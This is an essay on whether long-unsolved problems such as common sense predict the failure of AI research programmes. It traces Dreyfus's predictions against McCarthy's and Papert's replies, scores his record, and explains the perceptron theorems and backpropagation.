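# Do Unsolved Problems Predict That AI Research Programmes Will Fail?

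## The argument from unsolved problems to failure

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with building machines that can do what people do by thinking. Critics have long expected the field to fail, often because nobody in it could solve a particular problem, above all the problem of common sense. The argument from unsolved problems is the inference from "this problem has resisted all attempts" to "this research programme will fail". A research programme is a line of research whose members share some core assumptions and keep them while revising everything else.

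The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, suggested that the problem of finding a theory of common-sense physics might have no solution. The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed a programme of research on common sense in 1958 and was still working on it when he replied in an e-mail of 4 April 1986, *Reply to Dreyfus's*. McCarthy (1986) granted that the common-sense problem was still unsolved, but said that proving it unsolvable would take more than that. "It's just a fact that science takes a long time," he wrote. The problem dated from the 1950s, and one of the main ideas for attacking it had arrived only in the late 1970s.

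Hubert Dreyfus had said something close to this himself twelve years earlier. In November 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* in The New York Review of Books, and took it as an attempt to show on philosophical grounds that the aims of AI were impossible. Dreyfus protested in a letter, printed there in June 1974, that he had explicitly denied offering any such proof. He conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible. But he added in the same sentence that optimists could not dismiss his claim that computers can't be clever until they showed how a machine could either do without the human context or have it programmed in.

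Both men agreed that an unsolved problem does not prove that a research programme will fail, but they disagreed about what it does show and which side had the burden of proof.

### What the dispute was about

Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI, which builds intelligence out of explicit facts and rules. Later writers call this approach "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. In McCarthy's 1958 proposal, for example, a robot would store what it knew about the world as sentences of mathematical logic, including sentences about its goals and the effects of actions. A program would then try to deduce from these sentences that the robot should take a certain action, and if it succeeded, the robot would take that action. McCarthy's worked example was a two-step plan for getting to the airport.

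A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units joined by connections. It learns from examples through a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right outputs, so nobody has to write down the rule the network follows. Researchers called this approach connectionism in the 1980s and have called it deep learning since the 2000s. Symbolic systems and neural networks can run on the same digital computer, so "symbolic AI will fail" and "computers will never be intelligent" are separate claims.

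*Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2012) defines common sense as what every schoolchild knows about the world, together with the methods for drawing the obvious conclusions from it. Dreyfus's letter gives an everyday example. Someone who hears "The book is in the pen" knows roughly how big books and fountain pens are, and concludes without effort that the pen is a child's playpen. In a James Bond film, though, the book might well be in the fountain pen. The listener needs to know the facts about sizes and also when those facts are not enough to settle the matter. Dreyfus thought that programming would fail to meet this second requirement.

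### The premises

Nobody in the exchange set the argument out step by step. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The goal requires a solution to the problem.
2. The problem has resisted long effort.
3. It has resisted because of a limit in the approach.
4. No other approach is available.

If all four hold, the goal is out of reach. Each of them needs its own kind of support.

Whether common sense is required depends largely on the goal. Davis holds that almost every type of intelligent task calls for some of it, but MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood, performed well without it. In *Expert Systems and Common Sense*, McCarthy (1988) recalled that in experiments MYCIN had matched experts in such infections and outperformed physicians who were not specialists. Yet it had no concept of a doctor, a hospital or death, so a user could not tell it that a patient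 had died after the recommended treatment and ask what to do for the next one. McCarthy (1996) added that if the user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline, and the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. A physician using the program would presumably notice the problem. MYCIN could therefore be useful without common sense as long as someone who had it was supervising, but a machine treating patients on its own would need common sense itself.

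There is a further catch, which is that "the common-sense problem" can mean two things. It can mean getting a machine to behave sensibly in everyday situations, or it can mean writing down a theory of everyday situations in facts and rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), argued that the theory might not exist. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may simply learn to recognise typical cases and respond to them in typical ways, with no principles underneath. Suppose they were right. Nobody could ever solve the problem as symbolic AI posed it, and a machine might still pick up the ability in the way the child does. A goal that requires the ability need not require the theory. (McCarthy, for his part, could not see how their use of "typical" differed from the generality that a theory needs.)

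McCarthy granted that the problem had long resisted solution, but he and the Dreyfus brothers described the record very differently. The Dreyfus brothers wrote that the problem had "blocked all progress" in theoretical AI for a decade. McCarthy (1986), in *The rationalist approach to AI*, admitted that he had expected faster progress, but he counted the development of non-monotonic reasoning as a real advance. In this kind of reasoning, a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it if contrary information turns up. This bears on a difficulty that had troubled the logical approach, which is that nobody can list every condition under which a person can row a boat across a river, because somebody can always think of another mishap. With non-monotonic rules, the program assumes that the boat will work unless it learns of a reason why not. McCarthy said that more than this was needed.

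Years are also a poor measure of effort. In the 1982 draft, McCarthy wrote that few people had taken up the work on common sense and almost none had stayed with it. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, "thirty years without a solution" meant thirty years of work by a handful of people, which is much weaker evidence than thirty years of work by a whole field. Anyone who relies on this premise should be able to say how many people worked on the problem and how many different ideas they tried.

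The argument depends mostly on the claim that the problems resist solution because the approach is limited. Dreyfus understood this better than many who have adopted his conclusion. In his letter, he counted James Lighthill, a mathematician who had evaluated AI for the British Research Council, as an ally but criticized his reasoning. According to Dreyfus, Lighthill had argued mostly that further optimism was unjustified because past optimism had ended in disappointment. The only cause Lighthill offered was the explosive growth in the number of combinations a program must search, and an optimist could reply that better search methods might soon reduce that number.

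Dreyfus thought that a critic had to explain the failures. His explanation was that programs succeeded where the relevant facts were few and known in advance, and failed where anything might turn out to be relevant. In checkers, for example, the colour and position of a piece matter, but its temperature never does. Terry Winograd's program could converse about a display of cubes and pyramids, while Eugene Charniak, also at MIT, had not managed to write a program that understood a single episode of a children's story, because the story involved owning, giving and wanting. *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) quotes Dreyfus as saying that the difficulty of storing and retrieving common-sense knowledge "was a sign that something was seriously wrong with the whole approach".

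This is a much better argument than a tally of disappointments because it lets the reader predict where the next program will get stuck, but it does not yet establish a limit. The record of 1974 would have looked the same if open-ended situations were merely much harder than closed ones. To establish a limit, Dreyfus needed to explain why methods based on explicit facts and rules could never extend from closed situations to open-ended ones, and Williams did not think he had. Dreyfus had said, for instance, that people can tell the essential from the inessential and that machines cannot. Williams answered that solving a complex problem already consists in making this distinction, so Dreyfus had restated the failure without explaining it. McCarthy complained more bluntly that the critics claimed to have proved that logic wouldn't work, when their proofs were "merely appeals to intuition". He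 then offered some unfinished ideas of his own as "counterintuitions", which by the same standard don't prove anything either.

The remaining premise is that no other approach is available, and by the late 1980s neither party held it. The Dreyfus brothers described symbolic AI and the modelling of the brain as rival research programmes. They called symbolic AI "degenerating", Imre Lakatos's term for a programme that no longer produces discoveries, only repairs to itself, and they considered neural networks a serious option again. Their argument, as stated, applies only to symbolic AI. McCarthy did not claim that his approach was the only workable one, and allowed that AI might need processes other than logical inference. It is hard to see how a survey of the field could establish the premise, because it would have to include approaches that nobody has thought of yet.

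### Who has to prove what

Dreyfus avoids filling these gaps by demanding that the optimists show how to program the human context. Someone who cannot do so is not entitled to announce that AI will succeed, but it doesn't follow that AI will fail. A person may hold that the matter is open, and Williams replied that he had expressed no particular optimism. The same inference from unproven success to failure appeared in the press. The abstract of *Black knight of AI*, a magazine profile of Dreyfus, reports his view that computers will never think and states that "none of them have been able to prove him wrong", referring to the computer scientists. It is not clear how they could have done so without building a thinking machine.

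Defenders of AI can make the same mistake in the other direction by expecting a solution because nobody has proved a problem unsolvable. According to the Dreyfus brothers, AI researchers kept going because they were convinced that the common-sense problem must be solvable, since human beings have solved it. The human example gives some support to this view, because it shows that at least one kind of physical system has common sense. It doesn't show that the system works by facts and rules, and the brothers denied that it does. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, another reply from the same year, McCarthy (1986) acknowledged that his belief that AI would eventually grasp human affairs "is just an opinion", as was the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's belief that it never would. He compared their dispute to one about whether humanity will someday travel to other galaxies.

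### Four senses of failure

"The programme will fail" can mean four things, and they call for different premises.

Failure can mean that nobody will ever reach the goal by any method. According to McCarthy, Weizenbaum held this view, which depends on all four premises at full strength. Failure can also mean that one approach will never reach the goal, as the Dreyfus brothers argued about symbolic AI in 1988. A critic who argues this can drop the claim about alternatives but still has to identify the limit in the approach.

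Failure can also mean that a named project misses its target, as Charniak's program had so far done when Dreyfus wrote. This is a far more modest prediction, since it requires only that the project need a solution and not get one in time. An unsolved problem with no promising ideas for solving it can be good evidence for this kind of failure, even if somebody solves the problem ten years later. Failure can also mean that researchers or funders abandon the work. Winograd, by the Dreyfus brothers' account, "lost faith" in AI and began teaching Heidegger in his computer science course. Abandonment is weak evidence for failure in any of the other senses, because people give up on solvable problems and persist with hopeless ones.

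Which sense matters depends on who is asking. A funder seldom needs to know whether a goal is attainable in principle. Williams noted that Lighthill had asked whether AI was promising enough to spend scarce research money on, a question Williams had not raised. Dreyfus's burden of proof is fair enough for that question, because people who ask for money should give some account of how they plan to get past the known obstacle. A researcher choosing what to work on has to decide whether to persist, change methods or leave, and so cares most about whether the limit lies in the approach. A forecaster needs a probability and a date, and can't get either just from knowing that a problem is unsolved.

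McCarthy complained in his 1982 draft that much of the money for AI came from people who demanded quick payoffs, and that the field seemed to attract ideologically motivated attacks. Some scientists had responded by saying little about the limitations of their methods, and often by thinking little about them too, which he believed slowed progress. It also deprives funders and forecasters of a frank list of unsolved problems, which is what they most need from researchers.

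## Stating what is predicted to fail: the case of Hubert Dreyfus

Nobody can check the prediction that "AI will fail" without knowing which machines or methods it covers, what would count as failure, and by when. Hubert Dreyfus is a useful test case because he kept publishing for almost three decades and usually gave his reasons. Each time he raised the same difficulty for AI, which is that people pick out what matters in a situation without first going through everything that might matter. But his predictions about what would fail because of it changed from one text to the next, so it makes little sense to score his record as one prediction.

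### 1965: the digital computer

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) likened AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. He had also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. With two years left, Dreyfus reported that computers were nowhere near fulfilling these predictions.

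Dreyfus's explanation was that people process information in three ways that a digital computer cannot. They keep a vast number of possibly relevant facts at the edge of attention, they tell the essential from the inessential, and they leave meanings as vague as the task allows. For example, someone betting on a horse race normally looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

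Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on these abilities. Rote association and fully calculable problems such as tic-tac-toe hardly depend on them, and he expected computers to do well there. Chess and go have exact rules but far too many possible continuations to list, and he thought programmers would make only a little progress on them. He called riddles, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns "totally intractable".

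Dreyfus based his predictions on this classification. He wrote that significant developments in the two harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. He thought current difficulties suggested that "the boundary is near", and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. His answer to what anyone could do now was "Nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent." He thought people should cooperate with digital computers in the short run and think about "non-digital automata" in the long run.

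Dreyfus's target was the digital computer, whatever program it ran. He did not deny that some other machine could be intelligent. His comparison with alchemy leaves room for one, since physicists did eventually make gold from lead by working on the nucleus. He set no date. "Near" describes how far digital computers could go, so only a digital computer that had gone further could refute him.

### What he wrote about chess, and the game he lost

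Dreyfus wrote in the same paper, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He also reported that in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw in 35 moves.

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, recalled the pleasure of arranging the game and of seeing Dreyfus "very roundly trounced" in his draft memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). According to *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, an online list of the program's games, Dreyfus played White and lost in 37 moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, but the chess coach who annotated the game in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus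 vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) thought that too generous and rated him a beginner. The game therefore shows only that Mac Hack could beat a beginner, though the program also won a few tournament games.

The newsletter SIGART printed the moves with no comment except Dreyfus's own phrase about amateur chess. He protested that this misrepresented him, because he had stated a fact about existing programs and had made no prediction. Later retellings have certainly made his claim bolder. In an oral history quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt remembered him saying that computers would never be any good at chess. *MacHack Attack*, a history of the program, says he claimed that no program could defeat a ten-year-old, but his story about the ten-year-old reported only one game.

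Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but elsewhere in the same paper he had made a prediction about chess, his standard example of an activity with exact rules and too many possibilities. He had said that significant developments in chess must wait for a new kind of computer. He argued that to judge whether a piece is in danger, a program has to consider things like the possibility of a forced mate, and to judge those it has to know which pieces are in danger. A program that kept refining its definitions would therefore end up in a loop, and its limits would then be a matter of principle. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written the disputed sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear, and whether he would call his whole thesis a mere statement of fact if a digital computer behaved intelligently tomorrow. The second question is fair, because a critic who means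 only that computers have not yet succeeded should not draw conclusions that depend on their never succeeding.

Five years after the game, Dreyfus (1972) acknowledged the loss in *What Computers Can't Do*. He added that Mac Hack seemed to have "reached a point of saturation", since it had lost every tournament game for two years, and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers. In 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus had named no year, but he was wrong about what digital computers could do in chess, since Deep Blue was one.

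### Papert's objections

Papert's memo is rude (he kept comparing Dreyfus unfavourably with his maiden Aunt Agatha), but it contains the most useful early analysis of what Dreyfus was claiming. Papert found three separate assertions in the 1965 paper:

- Computers have a limit somewhere.
- Research on AI has stagnated.
- The limit lies only a little beyond what programs can already do.

Dreyfus moved freely between claiming that computers have limits and claiming that AI research had stagnated, and Papert pointed out that the two claims need different support. Papert agreed that computers have limits, and said that people do too. Knowing that a limit exists matters to research only if somebody can say where it is. Stagnation is hard to establish without a measure of progress, and Dreyfus offered none. An outsider might also mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. The pioneers of aviation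 built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners in 1968 each solved a specialised problem and could not have built an aeroplane alone.

On the remaining claim, that the limit is close, Papert accused Dreyfus of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. For example, when Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, he wrote as if it could only check the entries one by one. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never considered how large or fast a computer was. The early failures might show that a task was beyond the machines of the 1950s, but a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might still manage it.

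Dreyfus knew of a good checkers program and put checkers in a different category from chess. Papert took the average number of legal moves to be about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, so a program that looks *n* moves ahead must consider about 7^*n* sequences in checkers and 30^*n* in chess. For six moves, that is roughly 118,000 sequences against 729 million. Dreyfus was right that this difference is enormous in practice, but it is still a difference of quantity, and programmers can reduce it by using faster machines or discarding unpromising moves early.

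Papert also confronted Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place, and nobody had reason to trust his method elsewhere. If the program was not significant, because it was not a world champion, the boundary might lie beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves.

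I think most of Papert's criticism of Dreyfus holds up, since Dreyfus had overestimated what the difficulties in AI proved. The large exception is that Papert, like his colleague Marvin Minsky, underestimated those difficulties. Papert wrote that "There is no stagnation" and was too quick to treat them as the normal problems of a growing science. Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had announced in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", but by 1982 he was telling a reporter that it was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

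### 1972 to 1986: from computers to facts and rules

In the 1972 book, Dreyfus also wrote that further significant progress was "extremely unlikely" in either cognitive simulation or AI in the narrow sense. He used the first term for programs that copy the steps people go through, and the second for programs that aim for intelligent behaviour by any means. He argued that the burden of proof was now on the optimists. He still thought it impossible in principle for a digital computer to reproduce directly what adults do in open-ended everyday situations.

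But the book left open whether a computer might start out like a child and learn its way to intelligence, which matters a great deal in hindsight. Dreyfus doubted it, because learning seemed to require the same abilities as mature intelligence, but he said the question went beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the day. He had set out to criticise attempts to program an adult intelligence ready-made. A careful reader in 1972 would have concluded that his argument was much weaker against machines that learn.

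In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) recalled how his argument had developed from there. By the book's second edition, in 1979, he saw common sense as know-how, a set of skills for dealing with things and people. To program it, researchers would have to turn those skills, along with human interests, feelings and bodily capacities, into an explicit system of beliefs, which "seemed to me a hopeless task". He was now arguing against a way of using digital computers rather than against the computers themselves.

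Dreyfus admitted that he had not been able to show why facts and rules could never capture know-how. His brother Stuart supplied what Dreyfus took to be the missing argument. Stuart argued that a beginner at chess follows rules but a grandmaster sees the right move, and that we have no more reason to think the grandmaster still follows rules unconsciously than to think a cyclist still uses invisible training wheels. Critics answered that the brothers had described how expertise feels but had not shown what produces it. Papert had made much the same objection to arguments from introspection in 1968. The training-wheels analogy doesn't really answer it, because the analogy shows only that experts need not be following rules, and Dreyfus needed to show that rules could not produce the same skill.

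The brothers also made one prediction that anyone could check. In their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine*, they predicted the defeat of Japan's Fifth Generation Project, a ten-year government effort to build intelligent machines that had begun in 1982. By June 1992 the Japanese government had closed the project and conceded that it had made little impression on the world computer market. The target, the meaning of failure and the date were all reasonably clear, and the brothers were right.

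### 1992: symbolic AI and neural networks

By 1992 Dreyfus believed that he had won. In his introduction to the third edition he wrote that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had "reached a dead end", and he called symbolic AI a degenerating programme. He qualified this claim, saying that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible and that the dead end was "for the time being at least". But in the same sentence he said there was no reason to think symbolic AI could ever succeed.

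Dreyfus also gave a date. He thought it "highly likely" that representationalist AI, by which he meant AI that treats everyday understanding as a system of beliefs, would be over by the end of the century. Its last serious defender, in his view, was Douglas Lenat, whose ten-year Cyc project aimed to write down everything that an ordinary reader takes for granted. Lenat gave Cyc a 60 percent chance of success. Dreyfus thought Cyc was doomed. His best reason was that a program that has to search for relevant facts takes longer as its store of facts grows, whereas a person who knows more about a situation finds it easier to think of what is relevant. Adding rules to guide the search would not help, because the program would have to search through those too.

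He also expected neural networks to fail, though he credited them with completing the downfall of symbolic AI. They let him answer researchers who asked what else intelligence could be if it was not symbols and rules. But the revived approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail", he wrote, because the common-sense problem came back as a problem of generalization. A network learns from examples and must then treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but what counts as the same type depends on what people find relevant, which the network has no access to.

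Dreyfus illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on photographs of a forest, some with tanks partly hidden among the trees and some without. The network correctly classified photographs it hadn't seen before, but it failed on a new set that the researchers took later. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus cited no source for the story, and its truth is disputed, but a network can learn the wrong regularity in this way.

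Dreyfus objected to restricting a network in advance to the kinds of generalization its designers considered sensible, because the intelligence would then be the designers' and would not carry over to other contexts. He was more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good human tournament player. But a learner in the real world has to discover which features of a situation matter, and if it kept statistics on every combination of features, the number of statistics would explode. The brain might cope because it has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, which Dreyfus thought far beyond any foreseeable computer. He concluded that substantial progress towards brain-inspired AI of this kind was "highly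 unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

### How the predictions turned out

| Year | Target | What Dreyfus predicted | Date he set | Outcome as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Digital computers playing games like chess | No significant developments without a different kind of computer | None | Wrong. Digital computers beat every human player. |
| 1965 | Digital computers handling everyday language and translation | "Totally intractable" | None | Wrong about the machines. Right that the methods of the time would not be enough. |
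| 1972 | Cognitive simulation and AI | Further significant progress "extremely unlikely" | None | Wrong as worded. Much better as a forecast about hand-written rules. |
| 1979 | Turning human know-how into explicit facts and rules | "Hopeless" | None | Right so far. |
| 1986 | Japan's Fifth Generation Project | Defeat | The project's ten-year term | Right. |
| 1992 | Symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence | A dead end | "For the time being at least" | Right so far. |
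| 1992 | Representationalist AI | Over | End of the century | Mostly right. Researchers turned to other routes to general intelligence, but some symbolic work went on, including Cyc. |
| 1992 | Neural networks | Will probably fail | None | Wrong. They are the basis of today's leading AI systems. |
| 1992 | Learning machines inspired by the brain | Substantial progress "highly unlikely" | "The foreseeable future" | Defensible for about twenty years, then wrong. |

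Some of these scores depend on how one reads "AI" in 1972. Dreyfus was badly wrong if it means anything a digital computer might do, but largely right if it means the programs he discussed. Both his defenders and his critics have used this ambiguity. The fairest policy is to score the words he wrote, then say separately how a narrower claim would have scored.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reached a similarly divided verdict on the 1965 paper. They called its account of the difficulties "astoundingly prescient" for its time. They thought Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons, as about ambiguity in language and the importance of context, but that he pushed his predictions to extremes. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages at least understandably and win the quiz show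 *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would invent new methods to get round the obstacles he described.

The paper is a little too kind to Dreyfus in places. It quotes him as writing that the boundary "may be near", but he wrote that it "is near", which strengthens the charge of overconfidence. It also credits him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, although Mac Hack was winning tournament games two years later. However, it dismisses his later statement that he had never claimed AI was impossible. He had a point, since in 1965 he left room for intelligent machines of another kind.

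### The same inference against two programmes

Dreyfus's two predictions of 1992, about symbolic AI and neural networks, appear in the same text and rest on the same unsolved problem. He said that network researchers had reached the stage that symbolic AI was at in the 1960s. Both programmes had produced some impressive results in narrow domains, but they needed common sense to go further, and nobody knew how to supply it. He inferred that both would fail. Symbolic AI did fail to produce general intelligence, but neural networks went on to translate, hold conversations and write software.

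So the inference cannot be reliable by itself. Someone who knew in 1992 only that neither programme had solved the common-sense problem could not have told which of them would get past it. Two cases are too few to yield a success rate, but they show that the unsolved problem did not distinguish the programme that would fail from the one that would not.

Dreyfus's arguments against the two programmes also differed to some extent. Against Cyc, he could point to a problem in the method that got worse as the project grew, because every added fact made the search for relevant facts longer. Against neural networks, he relied more on what was missing at the time. No current network had human-like expectations, no one knew how the brain produced them, and no foreseeable computer had the capacity. The lack of knowledge and the lack of capacity could both be temporary. His argument about exploding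 statistics did look like a limit in the method, but it applied to procedures that keep a separate tally for each combination of features, and a network doesn't have to work that way. Papert had complained in 1968 about this same step from one procedure to all of them.

Critics can name a mechanism and still be wrong, as the chess argument of 1965 shows. The circular definition of "danger" was a real difficulty for anyone who wanted a program to evaluate a position perfectly, but programmers avoided it by evaluating positions roughly and searching many moves ahead. Naming a mechanism gives a critic a much better case than listing failures does, but one still has to ask whether researchers could reach the goal without facing the difficulty.

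### What language models still lack

Defenders of Dreyfus now reply that language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, still lack what he described. They can find plenty of support in his 1992 introduction, which held that human beings generalize as they do because they have bodies, needs and emotions and have grown up in a culture. A language model has no body and no needs of that kind. Dreyfus also argued that when people choose the examples a network learns from, they are supplying the intelligence. On this view, the common sense a language model shows belongs to the millions of people who wrote its training text and to those who corrected its answers.

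All of this may be true, but it doesn't show that the prediction was right. Dreyfus said that neural networks would probably fail because they lacked these things. If they can do the work without them, he correctly identified a difference between people and machines but was wrong about its consequences. A defender can answer that he cared about real understanding, which good performance does not guarantee. That is a respectable philosophical position, but it is not a prediction about what the machines will be able to do, so we can't score it in a table like the one above.

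In one passage Dreyfus came close to a testable version. A television programme contrasting his views with Lenat's had mentioned Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, feelings and social skills, and that these might be "a necessary condition for acquiring common sense even from books". Language models learn largely from text and have none of these advantages, so they are about as direct a test of his suggestion as possible. One of Lenat's examples of the difficulty was "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Dreyfus thought that working out what Mary wanted seemed to depend on the reader's ability to imagine being in her place. Current language models handle such sentences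 routinely, which counts against him if common sense means drawing the right conclusion.

His defenders would do better with a different example from the same introduction. Dreyfus observed that after a change like the 1973 energy crisis, which the oil-exporting countries set off, even the people training a network may not know the correct responses. A defender could predict that language models will continue to do much worse than experienced people in situations that have no precedent in the models' training, and could say which situations, how much worse and until when. That prediction would be about a weakness in present methods, and much more modest than Dreyfus's 1992 claim.

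## Checking whether the problem is unsolvable or only unsolved

Dreyfus and McCarthy agreed that a record of failure does not prove a goal impossible. To prove that, a critic needs an impossibility result, which is a proof that a stated class of systems cannot do a stated task. In 1837, for example, Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. His proof does not rule out using other tools or accepting an approximate answer. Archimedes had a method that needs only two marks on the straightedge, and a protractor is accurate enough for ordinary carpentry.

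To use an impossibility result against a research programme, a critic must therefore also show that the proof covers the machines researchers are building or could switch to, and that the programme's goal requires the task as the proof defines it. Critics of AI have made at least three well-known arguments of this kind. All three start from sound mathematics but have problems when they apply it to real machines or people.

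### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. According to *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), perhaps a hundred groups went on to experiment with it. The machines usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems got harder. Minsky and Papert proved theorems to explain why.

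The trainable part of a perceptron is a threshold unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold. One task that such a unit cannot do by itself is exclusive-or, in which the output must be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *θ*. The unit then has to satisfy four inequalities:

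- Both inputs off, output 0: 0 ≤ *θ*
- Only the first input on, output 1: *w*₁ > *θ*
- Only the second input on, output 1: *w*₂ > *θ*
- Both inputs on, output 0: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the two middle inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the last inequality, so no weights will work, however long anyone trains the unit.

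The perceptrons in the book were more capable than this. They had a first stage of fixed detectors, each of which covered part of a picture and output 1 or 0, and a threshold unit that combined these outputs in a weighted sum. With a detector that outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, the unit can compute exclusive-or by giving that detector a weight of −2 and each single input a weight of 1. So Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture individual detectors would need to cover.

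Their opening example was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each detector covers only a small circle, and take a long figure in two pieces. Changing the left end joins the pieces, so the detectors near that end must push the total above the threshold. Changing the right end instead also joins them, so the detectors there must do the same. But the figure is drawn so that making both changes leaves it in two pieces. The detectors at each end then receive the same input as when only that end was changed, so both groups push the total up and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

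Their result about parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs is on, is more general. Exclusive-or is parity with two inputs. With *n* inputs, at least one detector must be connected to all of them. Liu, who has worked through the book theorem by theorem, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose no detector is connected to more than *k* inputs. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, so one can average the weights over every rearrangement of the inputs without changing any answer. The weighted total is then a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of inputs that are on. For correct answers, this total must be below the threshold for 0, above it for 1, below it for 2 and so on up to *n*, so it must cross the threshold *n* times. A polynomial of degree *k* can do that at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. For a picture made of 100 squares, some detector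 must be connected to all 100, so the machine can't compute parity by combining only local evidence.

These theorems are about perceptrons with limited detectors, and the tasks are easier for some other kinds of machine. As Liu explains, the same book shows that a small program with memory for two locations can test for connectedness by moving around the picture step by step.

### The judgement about more layers

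The obvious solution was to let the network develop its own detectors, which researchers now call hidden units. One hidden unit is enough for exclusive-or. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give an example with its weights. The hidden unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit's total is 1, so it comes on. When both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

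Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a network with enough hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. But nobody had a rule for training hidden units that was as dependable as the one for a single layer. Minsky and Papert's book, *Perceptrons*, discussed extending the theory to networks with more layers and reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is a strong claim to base on one phrase, but the phrase plainly reports an intuition, and a careful reader would not have taken it for a theorem. In 1971 Minsky and Papert told their funders that virtually nothing was known about what multilayer networks could compute, and that they believed such networks could compute little more than a simple perceptron.

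Rumelhart and colleagues supplied a training procedure that worked. After the network computes its output for an example, the procedure compares this output with the correct one. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The calculation needs units that respond gradually, so they replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. They trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and a network got stuck only twice, with weights that no small change would improve. One successful run took 558 passes through the four examples. They also trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs.

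None of this contradicted the parity theorem, which had ruled out local detectors. The hidden units in these parity solutions count how many inputs are on, so they depend on the whole input, as the theorem requires.

Neural networks lost much of their support in the years after Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proving that the neural network approach to modelling the mind was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He admitted that some hostility had been behind the research, and that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer perceptrons were the heart of the approach. But he also pointed out that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons *can* do, and complained that AI researchers wanted a verdict on the machine when he and Minsky had been studying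 which tasks suited it.

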